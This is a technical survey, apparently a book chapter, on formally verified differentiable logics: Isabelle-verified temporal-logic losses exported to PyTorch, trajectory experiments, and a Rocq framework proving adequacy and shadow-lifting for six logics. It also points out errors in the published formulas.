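Suppose an object must stay out of a disc of radius 0.1, and let $d$ be its distance from the centre. The requirement is $\Box(0.1 \le d)$. If $d$ is 0.30, 0.08 and 0.25 at three successive steps, the formula is false because the object is inside the disc by 0.02 at the second step. The formula $\mathcal{N}(0.1 \le d)$, where $\mathcal{N}$ means "next", is false at the first step and true at the second. It is false at the third because no step follows. So "not next $\varphi$" is true at the last step, while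 "next not $\varphi$" is false. On infinite paths the two are equivalent.

### The loss and its smoothing

The Isabelle development is a deep embedding, with one datatype for the four comparisons and another for the formulas built from them. The function `eval` takes a formula and a path and returns true or false. To check that `eval` has the intended meaning, Chevallier and Whyte proved familiar equivalences, for example that "always always $\varphi$" is the same as "always $\varphi$". The formula datatype has no negation. As in DL2, a separate function rewrites a formula into its negation, and here Isabelle checks that the result is the negation.

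The loss (lower is truer) follows the same recursion as `eval`. Write $\mathcal{L}_t(\varphi)$ for the loss of $\varphi$ on the part of the path from step $t$ onwards. The main clauses are

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathcal{L}_t(a \le b) &= \max\nolimits_\gamma(a_t - b_t,\, 0), & \mathcal{L}_t(a \ne b) &= e^{-(a_t - b_t)^2/2\gamma},\\
\mathcal{L}_t(\varphi \wedge \psi) &= \max\nolimits_\gamma(\mathcal{L}_t(\varphi), \mathcal{L}_t(\psi)), & \mathcal{L}_t(\varphi \vee \psi) &= \min\nolimits_\gamma(\mathcal{L}_t(\varphi), \mathcal{L}_t(\psi)),\\
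\mathcal{L}_t(\Box\varphi) &= \max\nolimits_\gamma(\mathcal{L}_t(\varphi), \mathcal{L}_{t+1}(\Box\varphi)), & \mathcal{L}_t(\Diamond\varphi) &= \min\nolimits_\gamma(\mathcal{L}_t(\varphi), \mathcal{L}_{t+1}(\Diamond\varphi)),\\
\mathcal{L}_t(\mathcal{N}\varphi) &= \mathcal{L}_{t+1}(\varphi), & \mathcal{L}_t(\varphi\,\mathcal{U}\,\psi) &= \min\nolimits_\gamma\big(\mathcal{L}_t(\psi), \max\nolimits_\gamma(\mathcal{L}_t(\varphi), \mathcal{L}_{t+1}(\varphi\,\mathcal{U}\,\psi))\big).
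\end{aligned}$$

The smoothed maximum and minimum, for $\gamma > 0$, are

$$\max\nolimits_\gamma(u, v) = \gamma \ln\big(e^{u/\gamma} + e^{v/\gamma}\big), \qquad \min\nolimits_\gamma(u, v) = -\max\nolimits_\gamma(-u, -v).$$

For $\gamma \le 0$ they are the ordinary maximum and minimum, and the loss of $a \ne b$ is 1 if the numbers are equal and 0 otherwise.

Every formula has loss 1, meaning "false", past the end of the path, so "next" has the right value at the last step. "Always" and "until" use 0 there instead, because otherwise no finite path could satisfy "always".

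The choice of 1 also caps the loss for "eventually" at 1. If an object must reach a point but every step of its path is more than 1 unit away from it, the smoothed minimum settles at 1 and the gradient nearly vanishes. The Edinburgh experiments avoid this because they use a small part of the plane, with all the targets close to the path.

### What Isabelle proved

The main theorem is Boolean adequacy, which the papers call soundness. For every formula $\varphi$ and every finite path,

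$$\lim_{\gamma \to 0} \mathcal{L}(\varphi, \gamma) = 0 \iff \varphi \text{ is true on the path.}$$

The proof has two parts. With $\gamma = 0$, the loss is zero exactly when the formula is true. This takes an induction on both the formula and the path, since each step of the recursion shortens one or the other. The remaining part is that, for a fixed path, the loss is continuous in $\gamma$ at 0, so that the limit equals the value at 0. For the smoothed maximum one can see this from the inequality

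$$\max(u, v) \le \max\nolimits_\gamma(u, v) \le \max(u, v) + \gamma \ln 2.$$

The theorem doesn't require the loss to be continuous in the path, and at $\gamma = 0$ it isn't, because the loss of $a \ne b$ jumps.

Training needs a fixed positive $\gamma$, and there the theorem gives no value for the loss. The definitions do. For "always $a \le b$" on a path of $N$ steps, they unfold to

$$\mathcal{L} = \gamma \ln\Big(1 + N + \sum_{t=1}^{N} e^{(a_t - b_t)/\gamma}\Big).$$

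In the obstacle example, the exact loss is 0.02, and the smoothed loss with $\gamma = 0.005$ is 0.0204. If the object had stayed 0.12 from the centre at the second step, the formula would be true, but the smoothed loss would still be about 0.007. The smoothed loss stays above $\gamma \ln(N + 1)$ however safe the path is.

The minimum has an error in the other direction, which can make the loss negative. Chevallier and Whyte list $\mathcal{L} \ge 0$ among the properties the loss needs, but $\min_\gamma(0, 0) = -\gamma \ln 2$. An "eventually" formula that comfortably holds at all of 100 steps has a loss of about −0.023 when $\gamma = 0.005$. *Formally Verified Neurosymbolic Trajectory Learning via Tensor-based Linear Temporal Logic* (Chevallier, Smola and colleagues, 2025) proves that the loss is non-negative only for $\gamma = 0$. Gradient descent can work with a negative loss, but a reader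 of the training log can't treat zero as the border between true and false.

The other main theorem concerns the derivative. DL2 and its temporal extension left differentiation to PyTorch, a widely used library for training neural networks, including at points where the loss has a kink. The Edinburgh group instead wrote down a function $d\mathcal{L}$, which applies the chain rule to each clause of the loss. For the smoothed maximum it gives

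$$d\max\nolimits_\gamma(u, v) = \frac{e^{u/\gamma}\,du + e^{v/\gamma}\,dv}{e^{u/\gamma} + e^{v/\gamma}}.$$

The theorem is that $d\mathcal{L}$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to any single number at any step of the path, provided $\gamma > 0$. To state it, Chevallier and Whyte defined a function that replaces one entry of the path with a variable $y$, so that the loss becomes a function of $y$ alone.

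A correct derivative may still be useless for training. If a formula requires $a \ne b$ and the two numbers are equal, the loss is at the top of a bell curve, where its derivative is zero, so gradient descent leaves them equal.

The 2025 paper adds proofs that "and" and "or" are commutative and associative for every $\gamma$. However, "$\varphi$ and $\varphi$" has the same loss as $\varphi$ only in the limit as $\gamma \to 0$, because $\max_\gamma(u, u) = u + \gamma \ln 2$. This is consistent with the result that no smooth conjunction can be idempotent, associative and shadow-lifting at once. Chevallier and colleagues leave shadow-lifting to future work, but it follows from the formula for $d\max_\gamma$, in which both weights are positive and both are ½ when $u = v$.

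When $\gamma$ is small, though, the conjunct with the smaller loss gets a tiny weight unless the two losses are close. In the earlier example, "$a \le b$" is violated by 0.2 and "$a \le 1$" by 0.3. The weight of the smaller violation is 0.28 at $\gamma = 0.1$, but about two billionths at $\gamma = 0.005$, the value used in the experiments with neural networks. In practice, the smaller violation then has no effect, just as with the exact maximum.

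### From Isabelle to PyTorch

Isabelle can turn a definition into a program in several languages, but not Python. The group exported $\mathcal{L}$ and $d\mathcal{L}$ to OCaml, a functional language, and called the result from Python through an existing library. PyTorch lets users add a custom operation by supplying a "forward" method, which computes its value, and a "backward" method, which computes its derivative. The exported $\mathcal{L}$ serves as the forward method and $d\mathcal{L}$ as the backward one. PyTorch then carries the gradient back to the network's weights as usual.

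*Code generation from Isabelle/HOL theories* (Haftmann, 2025) explains why such code can be trusted. The generator starts from equations that Isabelle has proved, translates them into a small intermediate language, and prints that as OCaml. Each step of the running program corresponds to rewriting with one of those equations, so any result it returns is also derivable in the logic. Only the translation and the printing happen outside the logic, and the designers kept both small.

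This removes the need for translation by hand, the step where Innes and Ramamoorthy's code had diverged from their paper. The derivative of "until" alone involves nested smoothed maxima and minima that a programmer could easily get wrong.

Haftmann's argument doesn't extend to the real numbers, because Isabelle's reals are exact, while OCaml's floating-point numbers have about sixteen significant digits. Aransay, Divasón and colleagues' library file *Code_Real_Approx_By_Float* makes the code generator print Isabelle's reals as OCaml's floating-point numbers. The file opens with a warning that this replacement is "inconsistent" and ends by demonstrating the inconsistency. Isabelle proves that $\cos(\pi/2) = 0$, then runs the floating-point version, gets a tiny nonzero number, and concludes that $\cos(\pi/2) \ne 0$. It derives "False" from this contradiction, so the file is legitimate only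 for exporting code, never for proving theorems.

Haftmann also warns that nothing checks replacements of this kind, so they can introduce errors. The library file contains some. For example, it translates the natural logarithm, which the smoothed maximum needs, into an OCaml function called `ln`, but OCaml calls it `log`. A compiler would reject `ln`, so whoever exports the loss has to supply the right name by hand.

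An overflow is harder to spot. A floating-point number can't hold $e^{710}$, and with $\gamma = 0.005$ the expression $e^{u/\gamma}$ reaches that size when $u$ is about 3.55. Isabelle lets users replace a definition, for export only, by another that they have proved equal to it. Chevallier and colleagues used this to give the smoothed maximum a wider working range. For $u < v$ their paper prints

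$$\max\nolimits_\gamma(u, v) = \gamma\Big(\frac{u}{\gamma} + \ln\big(1 + e^{(v - u)/\gamma}\big)\Big).$$

This is true for real numbers, but it factors out the smaller of the two, which leaves a positive exponent. For an object 5.1 units from the centre of the disc, $u = 0.1 - 5.1 = -5$ and $v = 0$. The original definition gives the correct loss of 0, but the replacement computes $e^{1000}$ and returns infinity. Factoring out the larger number instead would make the exponent negative and prevent overflow. Isabelle accepts both versions because they are equal over the reals.

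The experiments probably avoided overflow at $\gamma = 0.005$, because their distances are well below the limit of 3.55. At $\gamma = 0.001$ the limit drops to 0.71. Chevallier and colleagues tried values from 0.5 down to 0.001 and found that 0.005 was the lowest to give stable results. Overflow could be one reason the results were unstable below that.

Some parts of the pipeline have no proof. One is the library that connects Python to OCaml, which handles only a subset of OCaml, according to Chevallier and Fleuriot's lecture *A Verified Neurosymbolic Pipeline for Learning Linear Temporal Behaviour*. Another is the function that converts a path's coordinates into the numbers the formula uses, such as the distance from an obstacle. The group wrote this function outside Isabelle, separately for each experiment. If it measured the distance from the wrong point, the robot would avoid the wrong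 place even though every theorem still held.

### Why the 2025 version uses tensors

The 2022 code was slow. It stored a path as a list of states, and each training step called the derivative function $d\mathcal{L}$ separately for every number in the path. A full test took between a few minutes and a few hours, and a GPU couldn't speed up the OCaml functions.

The 2025 paper rebuilds the definitions on tensors, the multi-dimensional arrays that deep-learning software uses. A batch of four paths, each with two coordinates at five time steps, becomes one $5 \times 2 \times 4$ array. The loss function returns one number per path, and $d\mathcal{L}$ returns all the derivatives in an array of the same shape as the input. Isabelle already had a formalisation of tensors, but it was impractical for generating efficient code, so the group wrote a new one and proved the main theorems again. They also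 wrote faster versions of some operations and proved them equal to the originals. For example, the original definition for extracting part of a tensor is recursive, which suits proofs, while the exported version copies the required stretch of the array directly.

The same experiments ran at least ten times faster. The new version also adds a "weak next", which is true at the last step.

### The trajectory experiments

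Both papers train a network to imitate a demonstrator's path, a noisy curve of 100 points in the plane, while obeying a formula. The network outputs the parameters of a *dynamic movement primitive* rather than the points themselves. This equation treats the movement as a damped spring pulled towards a goal, plus a force that the network learns. Training minimises $L_d + \eta\,\mathcal{L}$, where $L_d$ is the average squared distance from the demonstrator's path and $\eta$ is the weight of the formula. The baseline is the same network trained on $L_d$ alone.

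The tests were:

- **Avoid:** stay out of a disc of radius 0.1 around (0.4, 0.4).
- **Patrol:** visit (0.2, 0.4) and (0.85, 0.6) in either order.
- **Until:** keep $y \le 0.4$ until $x \ge 0.6$.
- **Compound:** avoid a disc around (0.5, 0.5), touch the point (0.7, 0.5) and keep $y \le 0.8$.
- **Loop** (2025 only): visit (0.4, 0.8) and then (0.2, 0.6), which forces the path to cross itself.

The 2022 figures are averages over five runs, with 200 passes through the training data.

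| Test | $\mathcal{L}$ without formula, 2022 | $\mathcal{L}$ with formula, 2022 | $L_d$ without, 2022 | $L_d$ with, 2022 | $\mathcal{L}$ with formula, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid | 0.0789 | 0.0239 | 0.0047 | 0.0146 | 0.0263 |
| Patrol | 0.1238 | 0.0049 | 0.0052 | 0.0312 | 0.0448 |
| Until | 0.0970 | 0.0207 | 0.0036 | 0.0158 | 0.0193 |
| Compound, $\eta = 1$ | 0.1612 | 0.0291 | 0.0044 | 0.0318 | 0.0284 |
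| Compound, $\eta = 4$ | 0.1611 | 0.0269 | 0.0055 | 0.0358 | – |
| Loop | – | – | – | – | 0.0486 |

Adding the formula reduced the constraint loss in every 2022 test but made the imitation worse. Chevallier and Whyte judged from plots of the paths that Avoid, Patrol and Compound with $\eta = 4$ satisfied their formulas. The Until path rose above $y = 0.4$ slightly too early. With $\eta = 1$, the Compound path cut through the edge of the disc and stopped short of its target, because the two losses conflict and at that weight the path still partly followed the demonstrator. In a short workshop version of the paper, Chevallier, Whyte and Fleuriot (2022) nevertheless write that the approach can "guarantee the expected behaviour". The theorems guarantee that the loss matches the formula, not that the trained network will satisfy it.

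The loss alone isn't enough to tell which paths succeeded. The Until run failed with a loss of 0.0207, while the Avoid run succeeded with a higher loss of 0.0239. Because of the smoothing, even a perfect Avoid path with 100 steps and $\gamma = 0.005$ has a loss of at least $0.005 \ln 101 \approx 0.0231$. The same calculation gives a minimum of about 0.0265 for Compound, and the successful run had a loss of 0.0269.

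In the 2025 tests, which ran for 500 passes, the imitation loss was 0.0587 without a formula and between 0.0681 and 0.0807 with one. The paper doesn't give the constraint loss of the unconstrained path, so only the 2022 results show how much the formula reduced that loss. Chevallier and colleagues report that most of the paths visibly satisfy their formulas and attribute the remaining loss to smoothing. Smoothing alone can't explain the loss for Patrol and Loop. A path that touched both points in the required way would have a constraint loss of at most $0.005 \ln 4 \approx 0.007$, but the losses for these two were 0.0448 and 0.0486. By the paper's definitions, each path must have missed one of its points by roughly 0.04 or more.

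The Loop formula also has a gap because it uses the weak "next". A path that ended at (0.4, 0.8) would satisfy it without visiting the other point. The demonstrator's path ends elsewhere, so the gap did no harm here.

A simpler experiment in the 2025 paper shows how training can exploit an incomplete formula. It has no network, and the optimiser moves the points of a 50-step path directly. When the formula required only that the path stay out of the disc, the path sped up and jumped across the disc between two time steps. None of its points lay inside, so the formula was true. After the group added a speed limit of 0.15 and an acceleration limit of 0.02, the path went around the disc in a wide arc.

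The way the formula is written also affects the running time. For a path with two loops, the natural formula nests four "eventually" operators, which require the path to reach the first point, then the second, and so on. On a path of $t$ steps, this takes up to $t^4$ evaluations. A weaker formula requires the path to visit each of two pairs of points in order, but doesn't order one pair relative to the other, and takes up to $2t^2$. For 100 steps, the limits are 100 million and 20,000. When the optimiser moved the path's points directly, only the nested formula produced the double loop, though each iteration took over 70 times as long. With the movement primitive, the weaker formula was enough. The double loop remained when Chevallier and colleagues removed the imitation loss to test whether it was responsible, so they credit the smooth paths that the primitive tends to produce.

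The $t^4$ comes from recomputing the same values. A program that stored the loss of each subformula at each step would compute each one only once.

### Irregular time steps

LTL$_f$ measures time in steps. Later in 2025 the group extended the method to signal temporal logic, which measures time in seconds. In this logic, $\Box_{[5,10]}\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ holds at every sample taken between 5 and 10 seconds from now. Earlier differentiable versions assumed evenly spaced samples or left out part of the language. *GradSTL* (Chevallier, Smola and colleagues, 2025) handles any spacing by shifting the window as the recursion moves along the signal. If the samples come at 0, 2.3, 3.9 and 7.7 seconds, the window $[5, 10]$ becomes $[2.7, 7.7]$, then $[1.1, 6.1]$, then $[-2.7, 2.3]$. The last window contains 0, so the sample at 7.7 seconds counts.

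GradSTL computes a truth value, where higher is truer, and its adequacy theorem is weaker than the one for LTL$_f$. The formula is true if the value's limit as $\gamma \to 0$ is positive and false if its limit is negative, but the theorem doesn't determine which holds if the limit is 0. The derivative theorem again requires $\gamma > 0$.

GradSTL's printed definition gives zero more often than one might expect, because its recursion mixes times with the measured quantities. With a speed limit of 1 over the next 50 seconds, and two samples one second apart with speeds of 1.5 and 0.5, the usual truth value is −0.5. The printed definition replaces the first sample's −0.5 by $\max(0, -0.5) = 0$, where the first 0 is the start of the window, and the whole formula evaluates to 0. The theorem allows this, but for small $\gamma$ the gradient at the sample that breaks the limit is also almost zero.

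The printed recursion also disagrees with the paper's standard definition when no sample falls inside the window. "Always" should then be true because no sample violates it, but the recursion makes it false. Empty windows are most likely with irregular sampling, which the group designed GradSTL to handle.

Their demonstration has no empty windows, because all its windows start at 0 and so include the current sample. A medical robot has 50 seconds to collect medicine from a cabinet, take it to a patient's bed and return to its dock. It must stop for 5 seconds at the cabinet and at the bedside, keep to a speed limit and avoid the furniture. The starting path is made of straight lines that cut through the furniture. Its 50 samples are placed more densely where a collision is more likely. After 500 optimisation steps, the plotted path goes around the obstacles and reaches each place. As in the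 simpler LTL$_f$ experiments, the optimiser adjusts the path directly, without a neural network.

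## 2024: several logics in one Rocq framework

The 2023 proofs about differentiable logics had dozens of nearly identical cases, and some cases were missing. Three of the people who wrote them, Ekaterina Komendantskaya, Natalia Ślusarz and Kathrin Stark, then joined Reynald Affeldt and Alessandro Bruni to redo the work in Rocq. Their 2024 paper, *Taming Differentiable Logics with Coq Formalisation*, puts six logics into one framework: Gödel, Łukasiewicz, Yager, product, DL2 and STL_ν. All six compute truth values, where higher is truer.

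The practical motive was Vehicle, whose compiler turns specifications into losses. Robert Atkey, Matthew Daggitt and Wen Kokke had already formalised differentiable logics for Vehicle in Agda, a programming language and proof assistant. According to *Taming Differentiable Logics with Coq Formalisation*, their work did not cover shadow-lifting, which needs a large library of real analysis. Rocq has such a library, MathComp-Analysis, which extends the mainly algebraic Mathematical Components (MathComp) library. The new development has 4,281 lines, almost a third of which are general additions to these two libraries.

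### A type that excludes ill-formed formulas

The framework is a deep embedding, so formulas are data. A single inductive type lists every way of building an expression. The type also carries an index that records what kind of expression each member is. In simplified notation, some of the constructors are

$$\begin{aligned}
\textsf{and},\ \textsf{or} &: \text{list of } \mathsf{Bool}_s \to \mathsf{Bool}_s\\
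\textsf{not} &: \mathsf{Bool}_{\mathrm{def}} \to \mathsf{Bool}_{\mathrm{def}}\\
\le,\ = &: \mathsf{Real} \times \mathsf{Real} \to \mathsf{Bool}_s\\
\textsf{lookup} &: \mathsf{Vec}\,n \times \mathsf{Index}\,n \to \mathsf{Real}
\end{aligned}$$

Here $s$ is a flag, either "def" or "undef", that records whether negation is defined. "Not" accepts only formulas with the flag "def". "And" and "or" pass on the flag of their parts, so a formula of type $\mathsf{Bool}_{\mathrm{undef}}$ can't contain a negation at any depth. Rocq rejects such a negation as a type error, just as it rejects a lookup of the 785th entry in a vector of 784. A theorem about only formulas without negation can therefore be stated for $\mathsf{Bool}_{\mathrm{undef}}$ with no further condition.

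"And" and "or" take lists because STL_ν has a separate conjunction for each number of conjuncts. A proof by induction therefore needs a hypothesis about every formula in the list, so the group had to write its own induction principle. In 2026 Affeldt and colleagues replaced the lists with functions that assign a formula to each of $n$ positions, which made the principle much simpler and removed about 650 lines. They also replaced the single flag with four, so that a logic can omit not only negation but also implication or one of two families of "and" and "or".

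Each logic has its own function that translates formulas to numbers, and a separate function interprets formulas as simply true or false. For a conjunction, the STL_ν function finds the lowest truth value among the conjuncts, checks its sign and applies the formula for that sign. Every translation maps a Boolean formula to a real number, with no restriction on the number's size, so the bounds of 0 and 1 on a fuzzy logic's values have to be proved.

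The language is smaller than the 2023 one, with no quantifiers or implication. It also has no $<$ or $\ne$, so formulas without negation can't express strict inequalities. In the paper's example, the formula for ε-δ robustness states only the conclusion, that the distance between $f(x)$ and $f(v)$ is at most $\delta$. The search for the worst input handles the "for all" and the condition that $x$ is close to $v$ outside the formula.

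The example also contains a mistake that a typed encoding can't catch. The paper prints the distance between two vectors as the largest of the differences $x_i - y_i$, without absolute values. If every output dropped by 5, this "distance" would be $-5$, and the network would count as robust. Rocq would accept a definition with this mistake, and the theorems would still hold because they allow any function from vectors to vectors.

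### Boolean adequacy, logic by logic

The table gives the main results. All six conjunctions are also commutative.

| Logic | Boolean adequacy | "A and A" has the value of A | "and" is associative | Shadow-lifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Łukasiewicz | no | no | yes | no |
| Yager | no | no | yes | no |
| product | yes | no | yes | yes |
| DL2 | without negation | no | yes | yes |
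| STL_ν | without negation | yes | no | yes |

Some proofs took far more work than others. Proving that conjunction is associative takes one line for DL2, where conjunction is addition, but about 100 lines for Yager's logic, which involves powers and roots.

The paper's general definition of Boolean adequacy, which it calls soundness, is that for each Boolean value $b$

$$[\![e]\!]_{\mathrm{DL}} = [\![b]\!]_{\mathrm{DL}} \;\Longrightarrow\; [\![e]\!]_{\mathrm{Bool}} = b.$$

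In a fuzzy logic, a formula with the value 1 must therefore be true, and one with the value 0 false. Gödel and product logic satisfy this for every formula in the language, including those with negation. The proofs go from the value of a formula to the values of its parts. If a product of numbers between 0 and 1 equals 1, then every factor is 1, and if it equals 0, at least one factor is 0. Product disjunction is $1 - (1-u)(1-v)$, which equals 1 only if $u$ or $v$ does. Rocq rejects an induction with a missing case, so the group couldn't leave out "or" as the 2023 proofs had.

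The definition does not cover formulas with values strictly between 0 and 1, and most formulas used in training have such values. For example, the framework gives the false formula "$1.02 \le 1$" a value of 0.99.

In Łukasiewicz logic, even the values 0 and 1 can be wrong, because two half-true statements have a conjunction of 0 and a disjunction of 1. In this framework "$3 = 1$" is half true, for a reason explained below, so the false formula "$3 = 1$ or $3 = 1$" gets the value 1 (completely true). The negation "not $3 = 1$" is also half true, so the true formula "not $3 = 1$ and not $3 = 1$" gets the value 0 (completely false).

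Yager's logic has the same fault, though it can take more disjuncts to appear. With parameter $p$, the disjunction of $n$ half-true statements is $\min\big((n/2^p)^{1/p}, 1\big)$, which equals 1 when $n \ge 2^p$. For $p = 2$, the disjunction of four copies of "$3 = 1$" is therefore 1.

The group first tried to prove Yager's logic adequate by analogy with the other fuzzy logics, overlooking that Łukasiewicz logic is the case $p = 1$. They list this among the errors they found using Rocq. The October 2023 version of *Logic of Differentiable Logics* already names both logics as exceptions. An analogy like this is hard to check on paper because most of the cases do carry over, but in Rocq the step for "or" can't be completed.

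### Adequacy without a greatest truth value

DL2 and STL_ν need a different definition because their truth values have no natural pair of end points, and adding $+\infty$ and $-\infty$ had given only a vacuous theorem. The group instead uses ranges of values. In STL_ν, a value of at least 0 counts as true and a negative value as false. In DL2, 0 counts as true and anything below it as false.

This version is stronger than the one for fuzzy logics because every possible value now falls into one of the two ranges, so the theorem applies to every formula. The converse follows, because if a true formula had a negative value, the theorem would imply that it is false.

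To prove adequacy for conjunction in STL_ν, it is enough to show that the result always has the same sign as the lowest truth value, $u_{\min}$. When $u_{\min}$ is negative, every term in the numerator of the smooth average is $u_{\min}$ times a positive number, so the result is negative. When $u_{\min}$ is positive, the result is an average of positive numbers, so it is positive.

The theorem fails with negation, because a formula with the value 0 and its negation would both count as true. The group considered removing 0 from the range of truth values, but this would complicate the comparisons and create a point where the loss has no derivative. They removed negation instead, which in Rocq only requires stating the theorem for $\mathsf{Bool}_{\mathrm{undef}}$.

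The paper describes the theorem as the first proof of soundness for any fragment of STL_ν. It also says the logic was introduced without a soundness statement, which is not quite right. Varnai and Dimarogonas list soundness first among their desired properties, defining it to mean that the truth value is at least 0 if and only if the signal satisfies the formula. Their table lists the traditional minimum as having this property, but because their language includes negation, even the minimum violates it when the truth value is 0.

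The language also has constants "True" and "False", which need finite values for the translation to stay within the real numbers. The group chose 0 and $-1$ for DL2, and 1 and $-1$ for STL_ν, and calls these choices arbitrary. The DL2 choices can be justified, though, because they give "A and True" and "A or False" the same value as A. Conjunction in DL2 is addition, so adding 0 changes nothing, and the disjunction of $u$ and $-1$ is $-(u \cdot (-1)) = u$.

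In STL_ν, by contrast, "and True" changes the value. If A has the value 0.5 and $\nu = 1$, "A and True" has the value 0.63. This is consistent with the theorem, since both numbers are positive, but a compiler that simplifies "A and True" to "A" would change the loss. In both logics, a comparison violated by 2 gets a lower value than "False".

### Comparisons scaled to between 0 and 1

For comparisons in the fuzzy logics, the 2024 paper replaces the tanh formula of 2023 by one based on the relative difference. For $a \ne -b$ it prints

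$$[\![a \le b]\!] = \max\Big(1 - \max\Big(\frac{a - b}{a + b},\, 0\Big),\, 0\Big), \qquad [\![a = b]\!] = \max\Big(1 - \Big|\frac{a - b}{a + b}\Big|,\, 0\Big).$$

This is why the value of "$3 = 1$" is $1 - \tfrac{2}{4} = 0.5$. In the earlier example, with outputs $a = 1.3$ and $b = 1.1$, the condition $a \le b$ has the value 0.92 and $a \le 1$ has the value 0.87, both higher than with tanh.

The group reports that some of its earlier comparisons were wrongly scaled. Nobody had proved that their values stayed between 0 and 1, because it had seemed obvious on paper. Proving adequacy in Rocq required proving this too, which exposed the errors. The paper doesn't say which formulas were wrong, but an example shows why the range matters. Without the outer maximum, "$3 = -1$" would have the value $1 - \tfrac{4}{2} = -1$. In product logic, "$3 = -1$ and $3 = -1$" would then have the value $(-1)(-1)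 = 1$, so a false formula would be completely true.

The printed formula for $\le$ still has a mistake, which appears when both numbers are negative. For the false statement "$-1 \le -3$", the difference is 2 and the sum is $-4$, so the fraction is negative and the statement gets the value 1. The true statement "$-3 \le -1$" gets only 0.5. With this formula, Gödel and product logic would not be adequate. Rocq accepted the adequacy theorem for all real numbers, so the formula in the code must differ from the one in the paper. Dividing by $|a + b|$ instead of $a + b$ would fix the printed formula.

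The case $a = -b$ needs its own definition to avoid division by zero. The 2024 definition gives 1 if the comparison is true and 0 otherwise. The table Affeldt and colleagues published in 2026 gives 1 whenever $a = -b$, which would make "$1 = -1$" completely true.

Even a correct version of this formula is awkward for training. Both "$0.001 \le 0$" and "$1000 \le 0$" get the value 0, because the difference and the sum of the two sides are equal. The truth value therefore jumps from 1 to 0 at the border and is flat beyond it, so a requirement that some output be at most 0 provides no gradient. This problem doesn't arise when both sides are positive, as in robustness with $\delta > 0$. Adequacy can't be used to tell the two cases apart, because it doesn't take derivatives into account.

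### Shadow-lifting as a limit

MathComp-Analysis had derivatives but no partial derivatives, so the group defined them. Let $\mathbf{e}_i$ be the vector with 1 in position $i$ and 0 elsewhere. The partial derivative of $f$ at a vector $\mathbf{a}$ is

$$\partial_i f(\mathbf{a}) = \lim_{h \to 0,\; h \ne 0} \frac{f(\mathbf{a} + h\,\mathbf{e}_i) - f(\mathbf{a})}{h}.$$

A conjunction $f$ of $M + 1$ conjuncts is shadow-lifting if

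$$\partial_i f(p, p, \dots, p) > 0 \quad \text{for every } p > 0 \text{ and every } i.$$

In MathComp-Analysis, the expression "the limit of $f$" always denotes something, even when no limit exists. A proof must therefore show that the difference quotient converges before using its limit.

The proofs for DL2 and product logic are both short. For DL2, the function is a sum, so each partial derivative is 1. For product logic, the derivative with respect to one conjunct is the product of the other $M$ conjuncts, which is $p^M$.

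Shadow-lifting guarantees the sign of the derivative but doesn't guarantee that the derivative is large enough to be useful. In product logic, when ten conjuncts each have the value 0.5, the derivative with respect to each conjunct is $0.5^9$, or about 0.002.

Gödel, Łukasiewicz and Yager logic do not satisfy shadow-lifting. Affeldt and colleagues attribute this to their conjunctions, which use a minimum or maximum and so aren't differentiable everywhere. This explanation is exact for Gödel logic, because the minimum has a kink wherever its arguments are equal. They state that these negative results are pen-and-paper arguments, not Rocq proofs.

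In Łukasiewicz logic, the conjunction has a kink and is also flat below it. With ten equal conjuncts, the kink occurs where each conjunct has the value 0.9.

### The smooth average and L'Hôpital's rule

The proof for STL_ν is much harder. The group's first version was about ten times as long as the proofs for DL2 and product logic. Varnai and Dimarogonas had sketched a proof, but only for positive truth values. In the 2024 paper, the group counts this omission among the errors it found. The omission is serious because STL_ν uses a different formula when some conjunct is negative, which is when the network violates the specification.

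Start with all $M + 1$ conjuncts at $p$, change one of them to $p + h$, and let $A(h)$ be the resulting conjunction. If $h > 0$, the lowest truth value is still $p$. Writing $s = h/p$, the formula for negative truth values gives

$$\frac{A(h) - p}{h} = \frac{e^{\nu s}}{M + e^{\nu s}} \cdot \frac{e^{s} - 1}{s}.$$

As $h$ shrinks to zero, so does $s$. The first factor tends to $1/(M+1)$ and the second to 1, so the limit is $1/(M+1)$.

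If $h < 0$, the changed conjunct becomes the lowest, which alters the weight of all the others. Let $t = -h/(p + h)$. Slightly rearranged, the group's calculation is

$$\frac{A(h) - p}{h} = \frac{1}{1 + M e^{\nu t}} + \frac{M e^{\nu t}}{1 + M e^{\nu t}} \cdot \frac{(p + h)\,e^{t} - p}{h}.$$

The first term tends to $1/(M+1)$. The top and bottom of the last fraction both tend to zero. Under suitable conditions, by L'Hôpital's rule, such a fraction has the same limit as the derivative of the top divided by the derivative of the bottom. Here the derivative of the top is $e^{t}\,h/(p+h)$, which tends to 0, and the derivative of the bottom is 1. The last fraction therefore tends to 0, and the whole expression tends to $1/(M+1)$ again.

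Since the one-sided limits agree, the partial derivative exists and equals $1/(M+1)$. With two conjuncts at $-0.3$ and $\nu = 1$, raising one by 0.01 raises the conjunction by about 0.005, which matches the theorem.

The calculation printed in the paper has slips in its intermediate lines, but the final limits are correct. For example, when $h > 0$, one term is missing a factor of $p$.

The paper also criticises the 2020 sketch for not mentioning L'Hôpital's rule. This is a lesser fault than the missing case, because the rule is convenient here but not necessary. The troublesome fraction is the difference quotient of $g(h) = (p+h)\,e^{-h/(p+h)}$ at 0, so its limit is $g'(0)$, which is 0. The calculation is even simpler for positive truth values, because $(A(h) - p)/h$ is exactly the weight of the changed conjunct in the average, and this weight tends to $1/(M+1)$.

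Varnai and Dimarogonas also had a general argument for the expected answer. As with two conjuncts, idempotence makes the partial derivatives add up to 1 and commutativity makes them equal, so with $n$ conjuncts each is $1/n$. The remaining step is to show that the smooth average is differentiable at such points.

The 2024 version of the rule assumed that the two functions are differentiable around the point $a$ and equal to zero there. Affeldt and colleagues later generalised it to require only that the functions tend to zero as $x$ approaches $a$ from one side. They contributed the general version to MathComp-Analysis, where unrelated proofs can use it.

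While formalising the proof in Walter Rudin's well-known analysis textbook, they found an assumption that the book leaves unstated. The proof relies on Cauchy's mean value theorem. For functions $f$ and $g$ on an interval from $a$ to $b$, that theorem provides a point $c$ in between with

$$\frac{f'(c)}{g'(c)} = \frac{f(b) - f(a)}{g(b) - g(a)}.$$

One step of Rudin's argument requires $g$ to be nonzero near $a$. If $g(a)$ were 0 and $g(y)$ were also 0 for some $y$ near $a$, the derivative of $g$ would be 0 somewhere between $a$ and $y$, which the hypotheses forbid. But the hypotheses don't fix $g(a)$, because a function can tend to 0 as $x$ approaches $a$ and have a different value at $a$. Rudin tacitly resets both functions to 0 at $a$. The Rocq proof has to begin by defining two new functions that are 0 at $a$, and then use those instead.

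### Where the theorem applies

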